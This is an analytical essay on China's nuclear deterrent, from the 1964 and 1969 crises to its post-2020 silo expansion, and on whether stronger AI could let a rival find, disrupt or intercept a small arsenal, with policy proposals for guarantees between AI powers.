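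The American documents do not support the claim. In Burr's account of them, the closest thing to a warning came in June, before Davydov's question, when the State Department official John Holdridge told a Soviet diplomat that a full-scale war could threaten much of the world's population. Holdridge was describing the dangers of war and did not promise to defend China. In late September, Kissinger asked Nixon for permission only to deplore reports of an attack, which would have been an odd request if Nixon had already threatened nuclear war.

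The United States secretly put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1969, and according to Free Government Information, State Department historians still could not definitively explain why in 2011. The alert is therefore weak evidence that the United States threatened the Soviet Union on China's behalf, especially as Nixon was also trying to end the Vietnam War. The journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon would have accepted a Soviet attack on China in return for Soviet help in Vietnam. Burr calls this claim controversial, and Kissinger worried about appearing to conspire with Moscow, which counts against it.

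### The third power or China's weapons

In 1964 the Soviet Union's role explains more of China's safety than China's nuclear weapons do, because China had none when the US president decided not to attack. Moscow refused to cooperate, so the United States would have had to attack alone, at greater risk and with less international support. But this refusal only partly explains the decision. An attack would have had serious consequences even with Soviet help, and Robert Johnson had given officials good reasons to think they could tolerate a Chinese bomb.

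In 1969, China's bombs and the United States were much closer in importance. Fear of a long ground war probably restrained Moscow more than either did. The United States seems to have mattered slightly more than the bombs, since Soviet officials asked how Washington would react but showed little fear of China's weapons. A Soviet general in Tehran, Sergei Krakhmalov, gave the Americans the impression that some Soviet officers hoped for American help against China. These conversations may have been part of a bluff, so they are weak evidence that concern about the United States prevented an attack.

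The United States probably did more for China's safety after the crisis. The CIA's *Soviet Thinking About the Danger of a Sino-US Rapprochement* describes Soviet fears that American gestures would turn China even more strongly against the Soviet Union. As US-China relations improved, Moscow had more reason to worry that attacking China would push its two opponents together.

China could encourage this protection but not control it. American officials had wanted Soviet help against China in 1963, and some still saw advantages in a Sino-Soviet war in 1969. China's leaders apparently understood that they had to give Washington a reason to prefer them to the Soviet Union. In April 1970 the CIA reported that Zhou Enlai had signed a secret directive ordering a "limited flexible approach" towards the United States to put Moscow off balance.

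## Why China has moved beyond a minimal arsenal

China's understanding with Washington against Moscow ended with the Cold War. Lyle Goldstein's *Raising the minimum* (2022) reports that in the 1970s and 1980s American strategists even considered how to strengthen China's nuclear deterrent against the Soviet Union. After 1991 the United States became the main opponent China had to deter. China still kept its arsenal small for almost thirty years. Then, according to official American estimates, it roughly tripled its stockpile in about five years. Because China is the best-known example of a state that relied on a few nuclear weapons, its expansion raises the question of whether a small arsenal was ever enough to deter its opponents.

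### China's forces in 2026

*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that China has about 620 warheads, compared with about 600 in *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). SIPRI's yearbook has the same two figures, but they are not independent confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda also produced them (*World nuclear forces*, 2026). The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) puts the stockpile in the "low 600s" through 2024.

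The breakdown below comes from *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), the table that Kristensen and his colleagues published with their estimate.

| Weapons | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| DF-31B missiles in new silos | 320 | 150 |
| DF-5 missiles in silos | 23 | 71 |
| Road-mobile intercontinental missiles (DF-31A, DF-31AG, DF-41) | 132 | 188 |
| Road-mobile regional missiles (DF-26) | 300 | 100 |
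| JL-3 missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| H-6N bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for weapons not yet in service | – | 19 |
| Total | 867 | 620 |

The biggest change is in China's missile silos. Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of them in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. It is also increasing its DF-5 silos from 18 to 48. These 350 new silos outnumber Russia's and equal about three-quarters of the American land-based missile force. China's six missile submarines are noisier than American and Russian ones. From China's northern waters their missiles can reach the north-western United States but not Washington, D.C.

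The total of 620 depends heavily on what is in the new silos. The US Department of Defense thinks China has probably loaded more than 100 of them with missiles. Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. They could match the official estimate only by assigning up to 160 warheads to these silos. Without those warheads, their total would be about 460. In *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, Korda (2026) suggests that the department may be relying on informants or intercepted communications, which outsiders cannot check.

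Forecasts are even less certain. The US Department of Defense expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The last two outside estimates differ by 20 warheads. If China added only that many each year, it would have about 700 in January 2030. It would have to add 95 a year to reach 1,000 by then. The department once projected 1,500 warheads by 2035 but has left that figure out of its last three reports.

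American forecasts have been both too high and too low. In 1999 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China might have more than 460 warheads by 2020, over twice as many as the Pentagon reported that year. In 2020 the Pentagon expected the stockpile to double within ten years, but by 2022 it thought the stockpile had already doubled.

The supply of bomb material will eventually limit the arsenal's growth. Kristensen and colleagues think China's existing stocks might be enough for about 1,000 warheads. Two new reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, could by some estimates produce 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At Lewis's figure of four kilograms per warhead, that would be enough for about 80 warheads a year. China says the reactors are for civilian use only.

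### What made a small force less safe

China had protected its missiles mainly by hiding them, but this became harder. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that technological change had made nuclear arsenals much more vulnerable. Improved satellites and sensors, and now software that searches their images, give an attacker a better chance of finding a mobile missile among its support vehicles.

Accurate conventional weapons added another danger, because an American president might be more willing to attack China's missiles with them than with nuclear weapons. China may have considered this when choosing sites for its new silos. According to Kristensen and colleagues, the silo fields are farther inland than nearly all of China's other intercontinental missile bases, and American conventional cruise missiles cannot reach them. But empty desert is also a cheap and convenient place to build, so the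 location suggests this motive without proving it.

Missile defence threatens the Chinese missiles that would survive a first strike. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty with Moscow that had limited such defences. It has not designed its system to stop Chinese missiles, but China cannot rely on that, because an interceptor meant for a North Korean warhead could also be fired at a Chinese one. Goldstein cites researchers at the Chinese missile force's academy who recall that Washington's original missile defence programme treated China as the main threat.

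Even a small defence matters a great deal to a small force. Suppose the United States has 40 interceptors and fires four at each incoming warhead, so it can engage ten. This would make little difference against 500 Russian warheads. But if only two Chinese warheads had survived a first strike, the defence could engage both and have 32 interceptors left.

Each row of the table adds one more of these changes to the earlier example of 20 missiles. Before any of these changes, the attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each missile, and 60 percent of the survivors reach their targets.

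| Change | Warheads expected to arrive | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 71% |
| Better surveillance halves the share of missiles that survive | 0.6 | 46% |
| Conventional strikes destroy a quarter of the missiles beforehand | 0.45 | 37% |
| Missile defences stop half of the remaining warheads | 0.23 | 20% |

The percentages are invented, but they show that improvements that look modest on their own can together remove most of a small deterrent. Under the conditions in the last row, China would need about 110 missiles to restore the original 71 percent chance, and 300 would raise it to about 97 percent.

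American policy gave China reason to expect the odds to keep worsening. Two states are *mutually vulnerable* when neither can prevent the other from devastating it in return. Successive American governments have avoided saying that they accept this relationship with China. Goldstein traces the reluctance to America's promise to defend its allies, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. This policy gives Washington a reason to keep improving its surveillance, weapons and defences. China has to plan for those improvements because a missile silo it starts building today must remain useful for decades.

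The calculation overstates how well silos would survive, because it assumes that new missiles are as hard to destroy as the old ones. Silos don't move, and independent researchers found China's in commercial satellite photographs in 2021. Their main advantage is that attacking them uses up the attacker's weapons. If the United States aimed two warheads at each of the 320 new silos for solid-fuelled missiles, it would need 640. That is about two-fifths of the 1,550 long-range warheads it was allowed to deploy under its last arms treaty with Russia, which expired in February 2026.

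Empty silos also help, as long as the attacker can't tell which ones they are. If China had loaded only 100, an attacker might still have to use 640 warheads to be confident of destroying 100 missiles. China once hoped its enemies would not know where to aim, but its desert silos now give them more targets than they may want to attack.

### Why the 2015 forecast failed

Few specialists expected growth on this scale. *Analyzing China's nuclear posture* quotes an earlier judgement by Fravel and Medeiros that there was little evidence that China planned to have more than 500 warheads. In a 2015 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Cunningham and Fravel wrote that China was "unlikely to dramatically increase its relatively small nuclear force". They expected only modest growth and better weapons. China began digging the silo fields less than five years after the brief.

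Cunningham and Fravel's forecast failed because they underestimated how far China would go. For decades, China had responded to stronger opponents slowly and cheaply, and they expected it to keep doing so. They had recognized the danger to China's weapons, and warned in the longer article behind the brief that American capabilities could put strong pressure on China to expand its force or adopt launch on warning.

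Their theory was also little help in predicting the size of China's arsenal, because the force needed for assured retaliation depends on what the attacker can do. Forecasting the arsenal therefore also meant forecasting American weapons and how pessimistic Chinese leaders would be about them. Relations between the two countries then deteriorated sharply, which made pessimism more likely.

The interviews behind the forecast were another weakness. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* summarises the views of Tong Zhao, a specialist on China's nuclear policy, who believes that many senior Chinese officials and experts do not know their government's nuclear strategy. If he is right, even frank interviews might not have revealed a plan to expand.

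Cunningham and Fravel may still have been right that China would keep its strategy of assured retaliation. Whether it has done so depends on why it built the new weapons.

### Why China built so many weapons

The simplest explanation is that China wanted to be sure it could retaliate. Wu's model suggests that it could not be sure in 2010, and the dangers have grown since. Most of the new weapons are suited to retaliation because they are hard to find or would take many weapons to attack. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan argued in 2023 that American strategy was driving the build-up. Kristensen and colleagues cite that article to support the view that new silos and faster launch procedures do not prove a shift to a more aggressive posture.

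This explanation does not easily account for the timing. By the mid-2000s, the United States had left the missile defence treaty and Chinese strategists were worried about American conventional weapons, but China did not start building the silo fields until 2020. It may have been waiting for suitable missiles, since the DF-41 entered service only that year. Or it may have considered the technical danger tolerable until relations with Washington worsened.

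Goldstein connects the expansion to Taiwan. In his account, Chinese leaders feared that Washington thought it could help defend the island by threatening a nuclear first strike. He says they wanted an arsenal large enough to convince even the most hawkish Americans that such a threat would be too dangerous. The US Department of Defense similarly judges that China increasingly wants its nuclear forces to limit outside involvement in a conventional war.

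We cannot tell from the number of warheads whether China wants security from attack or freedom to act against Taiwan, because both require a force that can survive. Being safe from nuclear threats also leaves China freer to use its conventional forces. A crisis over Taiwan would provide better evidence. If China openly raised its nuclear alert level to keep American ships away while its own nuclear forces were under no threat, Goldstein's explanation would look much stronger.

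Zhao disagrees more fundamentally with the idea that China is repairing a vulnerable force. According to Semafor, he thinks China expanded its arsenal mainly because Beijing believed that apparent Chinese weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. The wider aim was to undermine "US confidence in its overall dominance". On this view, making the missiles safe would not necessarily satisfy Beijing, because the expansion is meant to change how Americans see China. He also thinks China's approach to nuclear weapons is less distinctive than scholars once believed.

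Limits on American weapons would help to test these two accounts. If Washington accepted firm limits on missile defence and China then stopped adding warheads, China had probably been worried about its ability to retaliate. If China kept building anyway, Zhao's account would be more convincing. No such limits exist, so we can't yet make the comparison. The US Department of Defense reports that warhead production slowed in 2024, but this could be because China was approaching its goal, factories were behind schedule, or corruption investigations had disrupted the programme.

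National prestige may also have contributed, and Kristensen and colleagues include it in a long list of possible motives. China showed off several new nuclear missiles at a parade in September 2025, but it has barely acknowledged the silo fields, which counts against prestige as a motive for building them. Domestic politics is harder to assess. President Xi Jinping has removed a series of missile force commanders for corruption, and American officials have reported that some silos had faulty lids. These problems suggest that parts of the armed forces and the arms industry profited from the expansion, but not that those groups caused it.

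There is good evidence that China is preparing to launch on warning. The US Department of Defense reports that Chinese satellites can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders would have roughly 25 minutes to decide and fire, though they would have much less if the missile came from a nearby submarine. In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as it would have to when launching on warning. Launching on warning would also explain why China puts solid-fuelled missiles in silos that are easy to find, since it could fire them before the attack arrives.

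Launch on warning is still a form of retaliation. Fighting and winning a nuclear war would require different weapons, and the evidence that China is seeking them is more worrying but thinner. The department thinks China is probably pursuing warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, less than the Hiroshima bomb, for limited counterstrikes on military targets. It considers the accurate DF-26 missile well suited to carrying them. Pursuing such warheads would resemble the limited deterrence that Johnston found Chinese officers advocating in 1995. China might instead want them to answer a small American nuclear strike without destroying a city.

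Signs of a war-fighting strategy would include large numbers of low-yield warheads stored with front-line units and exercises in which Chinese troops used them first. So far China keeps nearly all its warheads away from their launchers, though Kristensen and Korda estimate that it may have deployed up to 34.

US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall warned in 2021 that the silos could give China "a de facto first-strike capability". Goldstein calls this a gross exaggeration, because China has no prospect of destroying the American missile submarines at sea. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

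China's desire for a reliable retaliatory force best explains which weapons it has built, and its dispute with the United States, especially over Taiwan, best explains the timing. The expansion consists mostly of long-range missiles, and the evidence that China is building them to fight a nuclear war, rather than to deter one, is too weak for that motive to explain it.

### Whether minimum deterrence failed

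Theorists of the *nuclear revolution* hold that nuclear weapons make victory between great powers impossible, so a state with an assured ability to retaliate has little reason to seek superiority. China's expansion is compatible with that theory. Its old force matched Waltz's version, and its new one is closer to Jervis's stricter standard of certain retaliation. That standard may require hundreds of warheads, early warning and high readiness, but China does not need to match the United States to meet it.

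Critics of the theory think that a state can lose its ability to retaliate as technology changes, and that governments therefore have good reason to compete for an advantage. China's experience supports the first claim. In the 1970s, American analysts called China's force a credible deterrent against the neighboring Soviet Union, but forty years later it was a doubtful deterrent against the United States. There is much less evidence for the second claim, because China has not built the weapons it would need to disarm the United States.

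The theory is less accurate in predicting how the two countries behave towards each other. Mutual vulnerability should reduce their fear and make arms competition pointless, yet their rivalry has grown. Mutual vulnerability could also make war over Taiwan more likely, if Chinese leaders conclude that the United States would never dare to use nuclear weapons.

Nobody attacked China while its arsenal was small, so none of this shows that minimum deterrence literally failed. Kristensen and colleagues think that even a large nuclear power could not prevent some Chinese retaliation, because China can scatter its launchers through tunnels across vast mountain areas. By Waltz's standard, China may have had enough weapons before it built any new silos. Its leaders evidently did not want to rely on that. Their decision to expand the arsenal is evidence of what they feared, but it does not prove that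 a smaller force would have failed.

Minimum deterrence seems to have worked under conditions China did not control. Its opponents had trouble finding hidden missiles, could not destroy many of them without using nuclear weapons, and had no useful defence against the missiles that survived. As those conditions weakened, China needed a larger arsenal to deter an attack. It can still claim to keep only the weapons it needs, but how many it needs now depends largely on what the United States builds.

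The purpose of the weapons matters as much as the technology. A small arsenal might persuade an opponent not to start a nuclear war. Keeping the United States out of a conventional war over Taiwan is a much more ambitious aim, and Mao never meant his few bombs to achieve it.

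## Whether a small nuclear arsenal would still deter rivals with stronger AI

Better AI might further weaken the conditions that protected China's small arsenal by helping an attacker find hidden missiles, intercept warheads that survive the first strike and cut off the leaders who would order retaliation from their forces. The danger is greatest for a *lagging AI power*, a state whose best AI systems are clearly weaker than those of its strongest rivals.

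The answer also matters to the leading state. A commentary from LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, describes a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The country that develops AGI first will not "rule the world" if nuclear deterrence remains intact, but if AGI threatens deterrence, nuclear-armed states will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

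Concern about technology and disarming strikes is older than today's AI. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, Lieber and Press's summary of their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, shows how much missile accuracy has improved. A warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance in 2017. At the 2017 rate, firing two warheads at each of 200 silos would leave two silos standing on average. Because silos are now so vulnerable, the dispute over AI is mostly about mobile weapons.

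### Finding missiles on land

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that AI will end mutual vulnerability unless it advances extremely quickly. They wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and explained their argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast.

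They accept that AI could help an attacker find mobile missiles. The United States probably already collects more satellite images, intercepted signals and aircraft data than its analysts can examine. Software trained on pictures of missile trucks, including those China parades through Beijing, could search this material much faster. Winter-Levy considers this kind of pattern recognition a proven use of AI.

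An attacker has to act soon after sighting a mobile launcher because the launcher keeps moving. If it can drive at 60 kilometres an hour and the last sighting is an hour old, it could be anywhere in a circle of about 11,300 square kilometres. If the sighting is five minutes old, the circle shrinks to about 79 square kilometres, which an attacker could cover with a few nuclear warheads. Faster launchers help the defender, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in.

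An attacker would need to locate every launcher at the same moment, and nobody has publicly demonstrated that ability. Radar satellites can see at night and through cloud but not into tunnels, and continuous coverage would take a great many of them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) reports that the United States is planning a constellation of radar satellites but will not launch the first until 2028.

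### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find because seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals. Navies listen for them instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far, the sea distorts it, and commercial shipping is making the oceans noisier. Nuclear-powered submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other underwater.

AI might detect a submarine by combining faint clues such as its sound, the magnetic disturbance from its steel hull, and the slight wake it leaves on the surface, which radar satellites can pick up in some conditions. Pimpale also expects satellites with lasers to find even stationary submarines within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

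This forecast depends on drones that don't yet exist in the necessary form. Most of today's drones have low endurance and limited ability to report back covertly, and an attacker would need enormous numbers of them to watch even part of an ocean. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

Submarines have failed to stay hidden before, though. Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. According to the Belfer Center summary, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. Winter-Levy agrees that the US Navy was good at this between the 1960s and the 1980s, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike.

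A lagging state with a few noisy submarines would be in a position more like the Soviet Union's than America's. It could keep them close to home and guard them with its own underwater sensors, as Winter-Levy suggests Russia and China can. But this protects a deterrent only if the missiles can reach their targets from there, and China's submarine-launched missiles still can't reach Washington from its northern waters.

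### Disrupting command systems

Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt a nuclear command system, though AI could also make mobile command posts easier to track. Sulmeyer argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (2026) that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic effects of cyber operations, and that AI will ease that shortage.

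AI can already find flaws in software, and Pimpale cites Mythos, a model made by the American company Anthropic, as a demonstration. But even he thinks an attacker is unlikely to be able to hack a launch-on-warning system outright, and he expects AI to confuse or delay such systems instead. A short delay could still help an attacker hunting for submarines and launchers at the same time.

Attacking a nuclear command network is much harder than finding a flaw in ordinary software. The attacker would probably need to stay inside the network undetected for a long time, and discovery could start a war. The attacker also couldn't rehearse on the real network, so it would have to build a model of a system whose details are secret. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit even if the attacker has better software.

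States can also prepare to retaliate without their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that a nuclear attack had destroyed the country. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to trigger retaliation if its leadership had been killed. Neither method requires advanced AI. But a lagging state would have weaker tools than its rival for finding flaws in its own networks, so it would have good reason to keep those networks simple and rely on old equipment.

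### Stopping the missiles that survive

A missile defence system has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track warheads moving at about 20 times the speed of sound, distinguish them from decoys and hit them. AI could help to predict the warheads' paths and recognise the decoys. But it would need good data about the decoys, and a rival can withhold that data or corrupt it with misleading tests.

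Missile defenses would also still need interceptors, even with better software. Winter-Levy mentions an American plan that could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's intercontinental missiles, but not a force the size of Russia's. A lagging state would therefore be in more danger with an arsenal the size of North Korea's than with one the size of Russia's.

Even a perfect missile defence might not protect a country from nuclear retaliation. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could approach a coast underwater. A state could also smuggle a nuclear device into enemy territory, much as Ukraine smuggled weapons deep into Russia to attack its airfields. These methods are slower and less certain than missiles, but a rival considering an attack could not ignore them.

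### Whether cheaper engineering would end mutual vulnerability

Pimpale thinks states have been unable to carry out a disarming strike mainly because it would cost too much. He argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth. The leading state could then build radar satellites, underwater drones and tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors together. A state with weaker AI would still pay the old prices for its countermeasures.

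His argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with what the other side must spend to neutralise it. The defence cannot keep up if stopping a $1 million missile takes a $10 million interceptor, but it can if the interceptor costs only $100,000.

That example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold fall in price. An interceptor would then cost the same as a missile. That might still be enough to defeat a small or poor state, since a rich rival could afford an interceptor for each of the state's missiles, but defence against Russia would not be cheap.

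Even the tenfold fall in costs is doubtful. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between 50 and 70 percent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free and other costs stayed the same, total costs would fall to between a half and a third of their current level. Some of the research budget also goes on fuel and test facilities, which AI can't replace. Pimpale counters that component prices also include a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to tell which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 even though its parts may cost only a few thousand. This makes large savings plausible for satellites, but it doesn't show that whole weapon systems would become ten times cheaper.

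Pimpale adds that more accurate weapons could weaken the moral objection to a first strike. Low-yield warheads that land within metres of their targets would produce little fallout, and he estimates that an attack might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. But an attacker would still have to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons and trust that none would be fired in return. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate such an attack.

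The outcome may depend less on how good AI becomes than on how quickly other states can adapt. Rivals would see a giant satellite constellation or missile defence system being built and would have years to respond, but they might not notice that the leader had become much better at analysing data it already collected. Winter-Levy and Lalwani worry most about a *fast takeoff*, in which AI goes from below human ability to far above it within weeks or months. Armed forces would still need time to test and adopt the new systems, but Lalwani accepts that a fast takeoff "could really change the calculus".

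So far AI seems to have made protecting a nuclear force from attack more expensive, but not impossible. A state with hundreds of well-hidden launchers could probably still retaliate. China's small, slow-to-launch force of 1974 would be much less likely to do so against a modern attacker.

### How AI could help the hider

The main objection to this fear of perfect surveillance comes from Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argued that AI may help the hider more than the searcher. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated systems for planning deception. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, a review of Geist's book on the subject, Karadeniz (2025) lists deepfakes, false signals and radar deception among the machines' methods.

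One technique uses two competing programs. The first makes fakes, the second tries to spot them, and each improves by learning from the other's results. People have used this method to produce realistic pictures of faces that don't exist, and Geist and Blumenthal think it could also produce the radar or heat signature of a missile launcher that isn't there. Another technique is to arrange decoys, real equipment and radio traffic so that neither a human nor a machine can make sense of the sensor data.

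The hider has an advantage because it owns the real missiles. It can study how they look to different sensors and test disguises on them, while the searcher has to learn from whatever it happens to observe. The hider can also mix false signals into its everyday radio traffic, so the searcher never gets clean examples to train its software on.

*More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin 2025) explains two further arguments from Geist's book. First, some of the data will be false, and an analyst needs a theory about which data to ignore in order to use the rest. Second, more data makes the computation harder, because software has to reconcile each new clue with all the others. In the earlier example of 20 missiles hidden among 180 decoys, there are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities for which 20 of the 200 vehicles are real.

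Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, is more cautious than Geist about this second argument. The proof that such problems are impractically hard applies to the worst case, which may never arise in a real war, and software can often find a good approximate answer much faster. In the decoy example, it could judge each vehicle separately without considering most of the combinations. But a disarming strike has to find every launcher, and an approximate answer good enough for an ordinary battle might miss one.

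*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese troops learning to change how vehicles appear to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data to an opponent's AI. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report, recommends that the American military look for ways to use AI in deception. The training and the recommendation show that people expect deception to work, which is weaker evidence than a successful test against a first-rate opponent.

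Geist also does not fully solve the problem that a lagging state can test its decoys only against its own AI. A rival's better system might detect a difference that the state's own system missed. Simple measures may therefore be more dependable than clever ones. For example, a state can put nets over long stretches of road to hide whatever is underneath, without knowing how its rival's software works.

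### Why an attacker has to trust the system

Lalwani imagines someone telling the American president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this. The United States could test parts of the system, but it could not rehearse an attack on every launcher and submarine at once, with China trying to stop it.

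Greater accuracy might not persuade a president who doubts the system. Suppose the system reports a 99 percent chance that it has found every weapon, but the president thinks there is a 10 percent chance that China has fooled it, in which case at least one weapon would certainly survive. The total risk that something survives is then about 10.9 percent. Raising the system's figure to 99.9 percent lowers that risk only to about 10.1 percent, because nearly all of it comes from the president's doubt about the system.

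This doubt protects the weaker state even when the system works. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist who studies military technology, calls periods when a technology is better than people believe "trust gaps". But leaders can also trust a machine too much. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe a computer over one's own judgement, and notes that AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

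Incomplete intelligence helped make American officials cautious about attacking China in 1964. If an AI system assigned high confidence to a mistaken list of targets, their successors could lose that caution even though their intelligence was still incomplete. They might then attack a weaker state that could still retaliate.

A secret ability to find every weapon would also be of limited use for coercion. To frighten a rival into giving way, the leading state would have to reveal that it could disarm the rival, which would then start moving and hiding its weapons differently. The secret ability is most useful to a government that intends to attack.

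### What a frightened state might do

A lagging state that feared for its deterrent could build more warheads, as China has done. Pimpale thinks this would work for a while, until the leader's lower costs let it counter each new missile for less than the missile cost to build. The lagging state could also shoot down surveillance satellites in a crisis to create gaps in coverage. But the leader might take that as the start of a nuclear war, since an attacker would also want to blind its opponent.

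Launch on warning is cheaper than a larger arsenal but leaves leaders little time to decide. Pimpale estimates that a submarine missile on a low, fast path could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. Even if China's warning system took only four minutes to raise the alarm, its leaders would have about six minutes to decide and fire. A false alarm or a cyberattack on the warning system could then lead China to launch nuclear weapons at a country that had not attacked.

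Fear of a strike on the leadership might instead lead a government to let junior commanders fire on their own authority. This would make the force harder to paralyse, but it would also let more people start a nuclear war by mistake. China's tight central control has avoided this danger. A government could also automate the decision to retaliate. Horowitz notes that China, the United States, Britain and France have all said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, but a state that expected its leaders to die in the first minutes of a war would be tempted to break that promise.

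These dangers would arise even if AI never made a disarming strike possible, because governments would act on what they expected. Winter-Levy thinks the likely result is a form of nuclear arms race, with more hostility and a greater risk of accidents. Pimpale adds that a lagging state might try to sabotage its rival's AI projects before the gap became too wide.

### Promises not to undermine other states' deterrents

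The leading state could try to prevent this by promising that its AI would not threaten anyone's ability to retaliate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this a *sovereignty guarantee*. They propose adding a secure processor to AI chips. The processor could prove to other countries how the chips were being used, or block forbidden work.

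A promise not to build large missile defences would be fairly easy to check, and the United States and the Soviet Union once had a treaty limiting them. Checking that nobody was developing an unforeseen way to find submarines would be much harder, because inspectors would have to monitor a country's entire research effort. Aarne and Petrie think such monitoring might become possible if AI systems running on the special chips eventually did most of the research, but they admit it would be intrusive and very difficult.

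They also consider *balance of power guarantees*, which would keep any state from getting too far ahead in AI in the first place.

| Proposal | What the lagging state would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the computing used to train AI | The leader would advance more slowly | Better algorithms get more out of the same computing |
| Limits on how capable AI may become | The gap in ability could not grow too wide | Requires tests that a developer cannot cheat |
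| Sharing the leading models | It could use the same AI as its rival | Hard to enforce without a trusted third party |
| A mutual veto over AI computing | It could threaten to switch off its rival's chips | The simplest version would also stop harmless work |
| One international AI project | It would have a part in the most advanced work | A very large political demand |

The leading state would lose much more from these arrangements than from a sovereignty guarantee, and Pimpale doubts it would accept a treaty that helped only the weaker side. Aarne and Petrie are more hopeful. They calculate that two rival blocs might keep an agreement if each saw about a 10 percent risk of catastrophe in an unrestrained race. They assume each bloc values winning 1.5 times as much as the existing balance of power and would have a 75 percent chance of winning if it broke the agreement first.

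An agreement is less likely to hold when one side is already far ahead. If we count both defeat and catastrophe as worth nothing, a state with a 90 percent chance of winning would keep the agreement only if it thought the risk of catastrophe was above about 26 percent. The lagging state therefore most needs the consent of the leading state, which has the least need for an agreement.

A sovereignty guarantee might protect a lagging state's nuclear weapons from every threat that experts could foresee when the two sides signed it. But by the time an unforeseen threat appeared, the leader could have an enormous economic and technological advantage, and the lagging state would have little left to bargain with except the threatened weapons. Aarne and Petrie conclude that lagging states may prefer to demand a balance of power guarantee early, while they still have military and economic leverage.

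## Whether limited AI capability could itself deter stronger rivals

A lagging state that could not get a guarantee from its rivals would have to protect itself. It could threaten to retaliate with its own AI if attacked, or to sabotage a stronger rival's AI before the gap grew too wide. China's history is a fair guide to threats of retaliation but a poor one to threats of sabotage.

### Deterring an attack and deterring a project

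China wanted its few bombs to prevent attack and coercion. It never used them to try to stop either superpower from building more weapons, and the Soviet stockpile grew more than sevenfold between 1964 and 1985. Most recent writing on AI deterrence, by contrast, is about stopping a rival from building more powerful AI.

A state can deter an attack by threatening to respond afterwards, but it has to act against a rival's overwhelming lead before that lead exists, because later it might be unable to respond at all. The nearest Cold War precedent is the American planning against China's nuclear plants in 1963–64, except that a lagging AI power would be the weaker side attacking the stronger. If the rival had already begun pursuing that lead, demanding that it stop would also be compellence, which is generally harder than deterrence.

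### What an AI deterrent would need

China's experience suggests that a small deterrent must meet four conditions. It must threaten great damage however far ahead the rival is, and it must survive the rival's first move. The rival must also know about it and believe that the weaker state would use it.

Cyber retaliation, an attack on the rival's computer networks, is the threat that depends most on AI, and weaker AI is clearly of some use for it. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from the AI-tracking group Epoch AI, includes an experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

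Doing great damage to a country is much harder. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that cyberattacks have rarely had a very large effect, even in wars involving states with leading cyber forces. Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute also suggest this. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model of mid-2026, attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It kept pace with a leading American model until step 11 and then stalled. Unlike a real opponent's network, the simulated one had no active defenders.

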